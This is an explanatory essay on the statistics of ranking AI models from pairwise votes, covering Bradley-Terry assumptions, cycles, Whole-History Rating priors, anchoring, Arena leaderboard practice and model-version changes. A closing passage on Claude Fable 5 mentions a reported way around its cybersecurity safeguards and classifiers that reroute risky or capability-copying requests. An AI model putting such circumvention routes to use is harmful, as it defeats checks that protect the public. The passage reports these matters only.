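Assuming a formula for F removes the slack, at the price of a stronger claim about the votes. One argument for the logistic curve comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom of 1959 *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) singles out among the work of that period. According to the axiom, the relative chance of choosing one option over another is the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a judge picks the best of three answers with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. The axiom then makes the odds of A over B in a two-way comparison equal to p_A/p_B, and similarly for the other pairs. Since p_A/p_C is p_A/p_B times p_B/p_C,

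odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C).

Two steps of 64%, at 1.78 to 1 each, therefore require 3.16 to 1, or 76%.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proves that Bradley-Terry ratings can reproduce every win probability if and only if this product rule holds. In log-odds form, the rule is that for any three competitors A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Setting one competitor's rating to zero and rating each of the others by its log-odds of beating that competitor gives these ratings. The rule then guarantees that the difference between any two ratings equals the log-odds of the first competitor beating the second.

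Fang and colleagues mention a well-known weakness of Luce's axiom, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time, and is then offered a red bus that differs only in colour. The axiom keeps the odds between car and blue bus even, so the car's share falls to a third, although the commuter has no new way to travel. They also describe a different justification for the Bradley-Terry model. Among all tables of win probabilities with a given average score for each competitor, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, so it adds the least further structure. This makes the model a sensible default, but the votes may still follow some other pattern.

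Conditions weaker than the product rule are also worth checking. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's probability of beating C to be at least as high as the larger of A's probability of beating B and B's probability of beating C. If both of those probabilities are 64%, the conditions allow the following results for A against C.

| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| No cycle | at least 50% |
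| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 64% |
| Product rule (Bradley-Terry) | 76% |

Suppose A in fact beats C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then fails, but Davidson and Marschak show that for three options, strong stochastic transitivity is enough for suitable numbers to exist. B is still halfway between A and C, and the curve rises more slowly than the logistic. A failure of the product rule can therefore mean that the curve is wrong, no single scale exists, or both.

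With more competitors, strong stochastic transitivity is no longer enough. Ryan gives an example in which the win rate rises with the gap between two competitors until it reaches 75% and then stays there. Two unequal competitors can then both beat a weak third exactly 75% of the time, which violates the quadruple condition. A judge who cannot tell a large difference in quality from a very large one would produce this pattern.

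Real leaderboards have many pairs of models to check but few votes for each pair. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit describes all of them with 426 independent gaps. Spread evenly, 9.24 million votes would be about 100 per pair. For an evenly matched pair, 100 votes give a standard error of 35 points on the gap, so the signed sum of the three gaps in a triple has a standard error of 60. That sum would have to differ from zero by about 120 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Useful tests therefore have to pool many triples, and Fang and colleagues point to formal tests of strong stochastic transitivity that Makur and Singh published in 2025.

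### How much the curve matters

The product rule is specific to the logistic curve. Under the normal curve, each win rate corresponds to a number of standard deviations, and these numbers add. The two rules nearly agree for small steps and diverge for large ones.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 64% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% |
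| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the weaker side wins more than twice as often under the logistic curve (one comparison in 82) as under the normal curve (one in 193). If a 64% win rate corresponds to 100 points on both scales, a competitor that wins 98.8% of the time is 763 points ahead on the logistic scale and 628 on the normal one. But for models within 250 points of each other, the two curves' predicted win rates differ by less than one percentage point.

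Comparing models several steps apart could show whether the logistic or the normal curve better fits a given set of votes. Suppose five models are ranked in order and each beats the next 64% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that the top model beats the bottom one 90.9% of the time, while the normal curve predicts 92.4%. Even if the 64% rates were known exactly, it would take about 1,400 votes between the top and bottom models to distinguish the two curves. Sites that mostly pair models of similar strength collect few such votes.

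Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that analysts usually prefer the logistic curve because it is easier to compute and its heavier tails fit real data better. According to Fang and colleagues, a 2026 model by Song and colleagues leaves the curve unspecified.

When comparisons can end in ties, it is less clear which probability should go into the formula. Chatbot Arena usually counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose A wins 50 comparisons with B, loses 20 and ties 30. Counting ties as halves gives A a 65% win probability and a lead of 108 points. A tie model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, also based on Luce's axiom, uses only the decided comparisons to estimate the ratio of strengths, which gives 50 to 20, or a lead of 159 points. When Ameli and colleagues applied the standard tie models to Arena's votes,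 the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs cut those errors by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar factor.

### A consistent order without additive gaps

Rating gaps can fail to add up even when the win rates rank all competitors consistently, for example when some competitors are similar. Ameli and colleagues also fit models that divide each rating gap by a spread specific to the pair, which is small when the two competitors' performances rise and fall together. Suppose A is a light update of B that gives nearly the same answers, slightly improved. A's rating is 0.2 higher than B's and the spread is also 0.2, so the logistic curve gives A a 73% win rate. C is an unrelated model with the same rating as B, and the spread between C and either of them is 1. A leads C by the same 0.2 but wins only 55% of the time.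 A's win rate against B therefore greatly overstates its advantage over the rest of the field.

A Bradley-Terry fit can even rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, where the first narrowly beats both others and the second beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose the first player wins 55 of 100 games against each opponent, and the second wins 70 of 100 against the third. The totals are then 110, 115 and 75 wins. Because the fit matches each player's total, it places the second player 12 points above the first, even though the first beats both opponents.

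Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. The model multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies, so the same difference counts for more between two consistent players. Giving each player extra pairs of numbers lets the model describe cycles too. They tested it first on artificial games that mixed a perfect rating scale with a perfect cycle. They hid 20% of the player pairs and predicted them from the rest. A model with a single rating per player made almost no error on the pure rating scale. On an even mixture, its typical error was 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for a model with two pairs of numbers per player.

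For games between computer programs, the improvement was largest in those known for cycles, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. The extra numbers did not help with randomly generated results, where they fitted noise. They also did not help with Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues have no explanation for either case.

They also analysed human games, 4.7 million from strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million from StarCraft II tournaments. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted model contained no cycle. The StarCraft II results did not become as orderly, even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games. Pairs who meet that often are likely to be elite players of similar strength, so these results provide little evidence about players who differ widely in strength.

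### Cycles

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking can match all three results. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among Go programs. They fitted ratings to seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Zen and two of the AlphaGo versions formed the cycle below. One of these versions relied on a network that evaluates positions, and the other on a network that proposes moves.

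| Pairing | Actual win rate | Single rating | Rating plus two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The single rating predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended model adds a cyclic term to the rating difference and predicts all three correctly. Across all eight programs, it reduces the log loss from 1.41 to 1.27. This comparison measures fit to known results, so we should expect some improvement from the extra parameters alone.

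Programs with different strengths and weaknesses can form cycles in this way, and so can the combined votes of judges who are each consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts a 50% win probability for every pair.

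Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a competitor's rating then also depends on which other competitors are in the data. Adding copies of an opponent it beats raises its rating. In rock-paper-scissors, adding a copy of scissors would rank rock first.

### Cycles and additivity with AI judges

The most detailed evidence for language models concerns AI judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models on the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally measures each model's win rate against one fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences.

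They first counted how often a judge's preferences broke transitivity on single instructions, using four sets of three models. For GPT-4-Turbo the rate was 4.0% when the three models were far apart and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it was between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four sets. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. Its verdicts depended mostly on which answer came first. The order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

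Order effects do not explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo also produced some on instructions where reversing the order of the answers never changed its preference. Adding a checklist of criteria to the judge's prompt reduced the cycles slightly, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or allowing ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judge models, also describes the gains from better prompts as limited.

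Averaging over instructions removed the cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, none of the 1,140 triples among the 20 models formed a cycle in overall win rates. Additivity still failed in places. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a competitor, won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The product rule predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a lead of 164 points instead of 131.

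Misses of this size can change a ranking that depends on one baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, all the rankings would be the same. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of places on average. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since models of nearly equal strength can swap places if a few verdicts differ.

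Both judges are now several generations old, so the rates provide little evidence about current ones. The rates also do not measure cycles in human votes, although Xu and colleagues expect human biases to cause some. Fang and colleagues' survey of September 2026 identifies cycles as a basic limit of the Bradley-Terry reward model and cites several recent papers, including two from that year, on preferences the model cannot represent.

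### When a misfit looks like movement

If the product rule fails, a static fit can mask the failure only partly, because the win rates of some pairs will keep differing from its predictions. A time-varying fit can also absorb the discrepancy by changing a competitor's rating whenever its opponents change.

Suppose A, B and C are frozen versions, meaning AI models whose weights, settings and serving setup stay the same. A beats B 64% of the time and C beats A 64% of the time, but B and C are level, both against each other and against the rest of the field. Under the product rule, C would beat B 76% of the time. A meets only B in one month and only C in the next. A static fit gives all three the same rating, so its predictions for A against B and A against C are each off by 14 percentage points.

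WHR gives A one rating per month. With both opponents' ratings fixed at zero, the two dates 30 days apart, and Coulom's drift of 14 Elo² per day, A's best-fitting curve declines by the following amounts.

| Votes per month | Apparent fall in A's rating |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 points |
| 1,000 | 124 points |
| 20,000 | 194 points |

A has not changed, and the random-walk prior limits the false decline only while votes are scarce. At 20,000 votes a month, the model predicts that A will beat B 63.6% of the time, close to the observed 64%. An analyst who checked only each month's predictions against its results would conclude that the fit was excellent.

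This can happen without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. The product rule requires A to beat C 76% of the time. With C fixed at zero and B at 100, comparisons with C put A at 147 points and comparisons with B put it at 200. If C leaves the site and B becomes A's usual opponent, A appears to gain 53 points. Random votes can also produce such a shortfall, because they pull every win rate towards 50%.

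Overlapping schedules make the error visible. If A had met both B and C in both months, a decline in A's rating would have implied worse results against both, which the votes would not have shown. Analysts can therefore compare predicted and actual wins for each pair within a short period. If A beats B more often than predicted and C less often than predicted in the same week, a change in A's rating cannot explain both results.

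### What a wrong model can still get right

A model that breaks the product rule may still rank competitors well. If every pair meets equally often, strong stochastic transitivity is enough to make the ranking correct. Davidson and Marschak show that this transitivity is equivalent to requiring that if A beats B at least half the time, A also does at least as well as B against any third competitor. A then has at least as many total wins as B, and with a balanced schedule a Bradley-Terry fit orders competitors by total wins. The ranking is therefore correct even if the true curve is nothing like the logistic. The guarantee does not cover Bertrand and colleagues' three players, because the second does better than the first against the third.

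Xu and colleagues recommend a Bradley-Terry fit as the remedy for inconsistent AI judges. They had all 20 models play each other and fitted ratings to the results. After a correction for answer length, the Spearman rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's September 2024 ranking was 96.4%, against 95.0% for the usual method of comparing each model with a single baseline. Kendall's rank correlation, a stricter measure of agreement, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Part of the gain may come from the larger number of comparisons, since each model faced 19 opponents instead of one.

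Forecasts can also remain accurate if future opponents resemble past ones, because the fitted ratings reproduce each competitor's average results against the opponents it faced. Matching those averages does not guarantee that the gaps between ratings are the right size, and neither a rank correlation nor the share of winners predicted correctly tests this.

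## How ratings from different dates are placed on one scale

Even if every rating gap within a given week is the right size, the votes do not determine how that week's ratings line up with the next week's. A static fit has one arbitrary zero point, but in WHR the votes leave the zero open on every date separately. Adding the same amount c to everyone's rating on date t changes no rating difference, and so no win probability:

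(r_A(t) + c) − (r_B(t) + c) = r_A(t) − r_B(t)

The value of c can be different for each date. Collecting more votes does not help determine it, because each vote depends only on the difference between two models' ratings.

### Changes that average zero

The random-walk prior settles the matter by assumption. Suppose the votes fix all the gaps among n models on two dates. One set of changes that fits those gaps is d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, and adding any c to all of them fits equally well. If v is the variance of the drift between the dates, the prior's penalty is

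Σ (dᵢ + c)² / 2v

This is smallest when c is minus the average of the d's. WHR therefore reports changes that average zero across the models present on both dates. (This holds when every model has the same drift variance, as in Coulom's version, and leaves the virtual games aside.)

Take ten models that visitors compare on two dates a year apart, with enough votes to fix every gap. One model gets worse by 100 points and the other nine stay the same. WHR reports −90 for that model and +10 for each of the others. Other histories lead to the same report, or to no reported change at all:

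| What happened | Reported for the tenth model | Reported for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth model lost 100 points | −90 | +10 |
| The other nine gained 100 points each | −90 | +10 |
| All ten gained 100 points | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 |

The histories in the top two rows produce the same votes, so no method that uses only the votes could tell them apart. With Coulom's drift of 14 Elo² per day, the prior penalizes the true history in the top row only slightly more (0.98) than the one WHR estimates (0.88).

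The same argument applies at every date in a longer record. Raising all ratings after a given date affects only the links that cross that date. For a small shift, the penalty on each of these links changes in proportion to the slope of its curve. At the best fit these changes cancel, so the slopes of all the curves in progress add up to zero. A WHR chart can therefore show some continuing models rising while others fall, but it cannot show them rising as a group.

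Whole-History Rating's estimate of this uncertainty is too small because it assumes that models drift independently. If ten models drift independently by 71 points a year, their average drifts by only about 23, and with 100 models by about 7. But AI models may well improve together, for example when their developers all adopt a new training method. Adding more models then reduces the estimated uncertainty about their common level without making the estimate of that level more accurate.

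### Frozen versions as anchors

A frozen version supplies the missing information, because the analyst knows that its true change is zero. In the ten-model example, suppose one of the nine is frozen. Giving it a single rating for the whole period determines c, and WHR then estimates a change of −100 for the tenth model and zero for the others. If the tenth model is the frozen one, the same votes imply that the other nine gained 100 points each. Standard WHR uses one drift rate for every model, so the analyst has to set the frozen model's drift to zero.

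The votes involving the anchor limit how precisely ratings from different dates can be compared. With 1,000 votes on each date against well-measured opponents of similar strength, one anchor places the two dates on the same scale with a standard error of about 16 points. Ten such anchors reduce the error to about 5. An anchor 400 points behind its opponents needs about three times as many votes for the same precision, because most of the results are predictable. The estimate also depends more on the link function at that distance. A long-running leaderboard therefore needs new anchors from time to time, and each should be added while the old ones are still receiving votes.

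Company product lines cannot serve as anchors. Suppose that within a year, ten companies each replace their flagship model with one that is 100 points better, and the analyst draws one curve per company. The gaps between companies stay the same, so WHR shows no change despite the large improvements. The votes do measure the improvement if each version is a separate competitor and old and new versions meet the same opponents in the same weeks. The new models then enter with higher ratings than the old ones, whose curves stay level.

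### The pull of the virtual games

The virtual games also influence the common level of the ratings, because only they depend on a model's rating itself. Real votes depend on the difference between two models' ratings, so they can correct a newcomer's gap to its rivals but cannot outweigh the virtual games' effect on the common level.

Suppose ten equally strong models stay the same for a year. Ten new models then arrive, each 400 points better, and visitors cast an unlimited number of votes. WHR estimates the 400-point gap correctly. But with Coulom's drift and one virtual win and loss per model, its ratings for the old models also fall by 15 points over the year. Lowering all the ratings at the later date brings the new models closer to zero, which makes their virtual losses more probable, and the prior penalizes such a small decline only slightly.

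A looser prior allows a larger error. With a drift standard deviation of 174 points a year, which Scarff chose for rock climbers, the same ten models would appear to lose 76 points. Freezing the old models removes the false decline. Centring each newcomer's prior on a level typical of recent entrants is another remedy, but that level then needs to be justified.

### Retired models and chains of evidence

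Visitors can vote between two models only while both are on the site. A comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 usually has to pass through the models that came between them, and every step adds error. With 1,000 votes between closely matched models at each step, the standard error is 11 points for one step and 35 for ten. Errors from a wrong formula may all be in the same direction. If each step overstates the true gap by 5 points, ten steps overstate the total gap by 50.

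Arena may retire a model when its provider withdraws it or releases a newer one in the same series, or when several providers offer models that are both cheaper and better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on the site and found that Arena had cut the sampling rate of 205 of them almost to zero without announcing it. This affected 80% of proprietary models and close to 90% of open ones. The site's public code listed 47 models as retired. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

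Two simulations show how retiring models could distort the rankings. In one, four models compete on two kinds of task, and the mix shifts from mostly the first kind to mostly the second. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When D retires halfway through, B and C rank higher than they do when all four models stay, and A and D rank lower.

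If all the votes between B and D came from the first kind of task, B would lead by 382 points. With an equal mix of the two kinds, B would win 55% of the votes and lead by 35 points. The distortion comes from retiring D while the mix of requests changes. If the requests had stayed the same and the votes had followed the Bradley-Terry formula, retiring D would only have made its rating less precise. WHR would not correct the distortion, because D's curve would stay level after its last vote.

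In the other simulation, which concerned missing comparisons, Singh and colleagues gave seven models true ratings between 1000 and 1450 and simulated 2,000 votes. The fit recovered the true order when every model could be compared with every other, but misplaced the bottom four when each could be compared with only a few of the others.

A static fit has a unique, finite answer only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Ford proved this condition in 1957. Singh and colleagues cite it and argue that heavy retirement could split Arena's data into disconnected groups of models, but they do not show that this had happened. Arena confirmed in August 2025 that votes involving retired models still count in the fit because they contain information about the remaining models, so retirement leaves existing links in place.

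WHR would return ratings even if no votes linked some groups of models to the rest. If no chain of votes connected the models of 2023 with those of 2026, the virtual games would centre each group's ratings near zero, and the two generations would look about equally strong. An analyst should therefore check that votes connect the models before comparing their ratings.

### What reweighting can repair

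Both simulations used the site's older ranking code. In July 2025 Arena began weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its two models meet, because new and retired models have fewer votes than long-standing ones. Singh and colleagues found that in early 2025 individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the start-up Reka. Arena now states in its evaluation policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

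If votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unequal sampling causes no systematic error in a large record, even without weights. Reweighting then only widens the margins of error, an effect that Arena acknowledges. Reweighting is useful when the formula is wrong, because the fitted ratings then depend on which pairs meet most often.

Take again the three models for which A beats C 70% of the time, instead of the 76% that two steps of 64% require. If the other two pairs have 100 votes each, the number of votes between A and C determines A's fitted lead over C:

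| Votes between A and C | A's lead without reweighting | A's lead with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 192 points | 166 points |
| 100 | 166 points | 166 points |
| 1,000 | 150 points | 166 points |

Reweighting removes the effect of the sampling rates by treating every pair that has met as if it had met equally often, and in this sense Arena's statement is right. But 166 points is still a compromise, and the result still depends on which pairs have met. If A and C had never met, their fitted gap would be 200 points whatever the weights.

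Reweighting also cannot make old votes reflect current requests. In the retirement simulation, B's 90% win rate over D came from requests that later became rare, and counting those votes more heavily leaves it at 90%. If the pair met rarely, reweighting gives each outdated vote more influence. Reweighting also cannot correct for scores that companies chose not to publish after private tests. It adds no information about the common shift in ratings between dates, which Arena's static fit does not need to estimate because it assumes that no model changes.

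### Fixed reference points

Arena's vote-based leaderboards tie their scale to one model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site sets Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, at 1114 points and shifts all other scores to match. Arena's changelog, which begins in July 2025, lists no change of reference model up to late October 2026.

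In a static fit, the reference model only sets the zero point of the scale. It cannot be used to detect whether other models have changed, because the fit assumes that they have not. Any error in its estimated strength also shifts every other score. For example, if Mixtral is the reference model, fixed at 1114, and new votes lower its estimated strength by 5 points relative to the other models, their published scores all rise by 5.

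The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from benchmark results, sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It needs two reference models because both its zero and its unit are arbitrary, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula already defines the size of a point in terms of odds. Because the two reference scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

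Arena's scores for agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, had a moving reference point until November 2026. Arena (2026) computes these scores from signals recorded for each session rather than from votes between two answers. It assigns a model at random to each session, and the signals include whether the user approves the finished task, praises or complains about the work, or has to correct it. A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the baseline's, where the baseline is typically an equal mix of all the models. In August, Arena (2026) published these scores as percentages, with Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%.

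When scores are measured against the field average, stronger newcomers lower everyone else's score. Suppose users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the field averages 60%, so the model scores +10 percentage points. If better models join and raise the average to 66%, the same model scores +4 without having changed. According to Arena's changelog entry for 18 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena now anchors its agent scores to a set of established models so that a score doesn't drop merely because the field average changes. The entry doesn't list the anchor models, so readers can't check whether they are frozen.

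The new scores in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) look like Elo ratings, but differences between them don't predict win rates, because this agent index combines several measurements of separate sessions. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. A 107-point lead would predict a 65% win rate on the vote-based leaderboards, but not on this index, even when its scores are anchored.

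### The dispute over falling scores

In May 2026 a developer with the username mayerwin presented *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a chart drawn from Arena's published leaderboard data. Each company has one curve, which follows its highest-scoring flagship model at each point in time. The accompanying text describes declines between releases as signs of "hidden nerfing", which means companies quietly making their models worse after launch, for instance by running them at lower numerical precision to save computing power.

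Readers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about what the declines meant. Several argued that scores fell because new, stronger models kept beating the older ones, and one called such a fall mathematically guaranteed. Another replied that the other curves had not dropped when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in June 2025. Someone else suggested that the answer depended on the anchor.

If the reference point moves, all existing scores move by the same amount. Suppose a site sets the average score to 1300, and ten new models that average 100 points higher join ten existing ones. Every old score then drops by 50, and the gaps between the old models stay the same. A uniform drop across companies would therefore suggest that the reference point moved, but Arena's vote-based scores have a fixed reference model.

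If the reference is fixed and votes follow the formula, adding a strong newcomer does not systematically lower anyone's rating. Suppose A is rated 100 points above B and beats it 64% of the time. A newcomer rated 400 points above B then joins and makes up half of A's comparisons. A beats the newcomer 15% of the time, so its overall win rate falls from 64% to 40%. A's rating stays 100 points above B's, because the formula predicts a 15% win rate against an opponent rated 300 points higher.

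Under Elo, a new model can take points from existing models. If the new model starts at B's rating, which is below A's, A loses about 13 points the first time it loses to the new model (with K at 20), because Elo treats the new model as the weaker opponent. LMSYS replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry fit in 2023, so this does not explain declines in the recent scores.

Adding a newcomer to a Bradley-Terry fit can still change an existing model's rating if the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, and the newcomer beats each of them 85% of the time. If all three pairs have equally many votes and B stays fixed at zero as the reference point, adding the newcomer lowers A's rating from 100 to 79, even though neither A nor B has changed. A different pattern of votes could raise A's rating instead.

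Scores stayed steady after Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, as they would with a fixed reference and a roughly correct formula. This refutes the claim that older models must decline, but it does not show that the declines elsewhere on the chart were caused by downgrades. Even a correct fit can produce falling curves, because the chart follows each company's highest-rated model. If a company has two equally good flagships with 1,000 votes each, the higher score is on average about 6 points too high and will tend to fall as votes accumulate. Arena also changed its methods. In May 2026 it started adding votes from converted chats, going back to March, and warned that scores would shift slightly.

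The chart is also poorly suited to detecting a real downgrade, because each published score comes from a static fit to all of a model's votes so far. If a model collects 20,000 votes and then gets worse by 100 points, its score will fall by only about 20 points over the next 5,000 votes. In the discussion, mayerwin conceded that the chart would show no decline if all models got worse at the same pace, which is another case of the common shift. An OpenAI employee denied there that the company switches to heavily compressed models under high load.

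One critic proposed ignoring the ratings and following the raw results between the same two models over time. This avoids the effects of new entrants, but it identifies a downgrade only if one of the two models is frozen, such as an open-weight model that Arena serves from the same files with the same settings. If a commercial model's results against several frozen models worsened in the same weeks, while the frozen models' results against each other stayed steady, the commercial model would be much more likely to have changed than the scale.

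## Model updates and the question of what counts as one competitor

WHR fits one rating curve to each name in the record, so the analyst has to decide what each name stands for. This is easy for Go players, because a name refers to the same person from day to day and most players gain or lose strength slowly. A frozen version of an AI model does not change at all, while a floating name can refer to one system on Monday and a different one on Tuesday, with no gradual change between them.

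### What can change behind a name

The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But voters judge answers, which also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request), safety filters that block or redirect some requests, the tools the model may use, and the reasoning effort, which sets how much work the model does before it replies. Answers also depend on the host, the company whose computers run the model, because hosts differ in their hardware, their software and the numerical precision at which they store the weights. Lower precision costs less to run but can alter the answers.

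A model's answers can change without a new release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok model on the social network X ran with altered system prompts. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A vote record with only the model's name would pool votes from before, during and after such an episode.

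Arena lists some variants of a model under separate names. Claude Opus 5 has one entry for high effort and another for maximum effort, GPT-5.5 has an entry for use with OpenAI's Codex coding software, and one NVIDIA model includes its number format in its name. In September 2025, Arena listed ByteDance's own version of its image model Seedream 4 separately from the copies on the platform fal.ai because the hosting differed.

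Names on the site can also move from one system to another. In March 2026 Arena added the date 7 February to the name of an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image, and gave the bare name to the latest version. An analyst who joined old and new tables by name would combine two models into one curve. When Arena renamed grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat, matching by name would have split one model's curve in two. In August 2026 the scores of another image model, Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, switched from fal.ai to the model's native endpoints (the addresses to which users send requests) under the same name. Dated names such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210 are safer, because "chat-latest" can refer to different systems over time and the date records which one the votes refer to.

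### Why a random walk has the wrong shape

The random-walk prior makes many small rating changes more likely than one large one. At 14 Elo² per day, the standard deviation of one day's change is 3.7 points, so an overnight gain of 100 points is about 27 standard deviations. The fit therefore shows a sudden gain as a gradual rise.

Suppose a floating name improves by 100 points overnight. It receives 100 votes a day, before and after, against well-measured opponents of similar strength. Taken alone, a day's votes give a rating with a standard deviation of 35 points, or a variance of 173.7²/25 = 1,207 Elo². Leaving out the luck in the votes, WHR chooses the curve r(t) that minimises

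Σ (r(t) − s(t))² / (2 × 1207) + Σ (r(t+1) − r(t))² / (2 × 14)

where s(t) is the true strength, 0 before the update and 100 after it. The first sum penalises disagreement with the votes, and the second penalises movement. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each day's rating is zero, which gives

r(t+1) − 2r(t) + r(t−1) = (14/1207) × (r(t) − s(t))

The left side measures how sharply the curve bends on day t. A curve whose bend is proportional to its distance from a fixed level approaches that level exponentially. Here the distance shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every L days, where 1/L² is approximately 14/1207:

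L = √(1207/14) ≈ 9.3 days

If t is the number of days since the update, the fitted curve is close to 50e^(t/9.3) before the update and 100 − 50e^(−t/9.3) after it. The curve has already risen 18 points nine days before the update and 47 points by the last day of the old version, and nine days after the update it is still 18 points short of the full gain. Its steepest one-day rise is about 5 points, although the model gained all 100 points overnight. Anyone using the curve to find the cause of the improvement would start looking a week or two too early.

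Whole-History Rating fits a smooth curve instead of the true step because the curve has a higher log-probability. The curve's penalty is about 19 units, half for fitting the votes less well and half for the change in rating, while the step's would be 357. More votes make the slope narrower, but its width shrinks only as the inverse square root of their number.

| Votes per day | L | Rise already visible a week before the update |
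|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 39 points |
| 100 | 9.3 days | 24 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 5 points |

Raising the drift rate is a poor way to handle a sudden model update. The variance w² would have to be 2,500 Elo² per day for a 100-point jump to be only a two-standard-deviation event, and at 100 votes a day the curve would then follow most of the random variation in each day's votes. If the analyst knows the date of the update, the simplest remedy is to treat the versions before and after it as separate competitors. If the date is unknown, the analyst can use a model that allows occasional jumps.

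### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to decide where one competitor ends. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. Anthropic said at the launch that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a classifier, but this still meant that some answers under the name Fable 5 came from a different model from the first day.

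Another safeguard, invisible to users, limited Fable's effectiveness on requests for help in developing advanced language models. According to the model's technical documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic did this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using extra fine-tuning. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

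On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic then withdrew them for everyone, as it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks a reported way around the cybersecurity safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement mentions no change to the underlying model.

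On 12 July Arena limited Fable 5's scores on its code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason and does not mention the text leaderboard. The system changed again on 7 August, when an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. By then the fallback model was Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Arena's changelog lists no reset for the August update.

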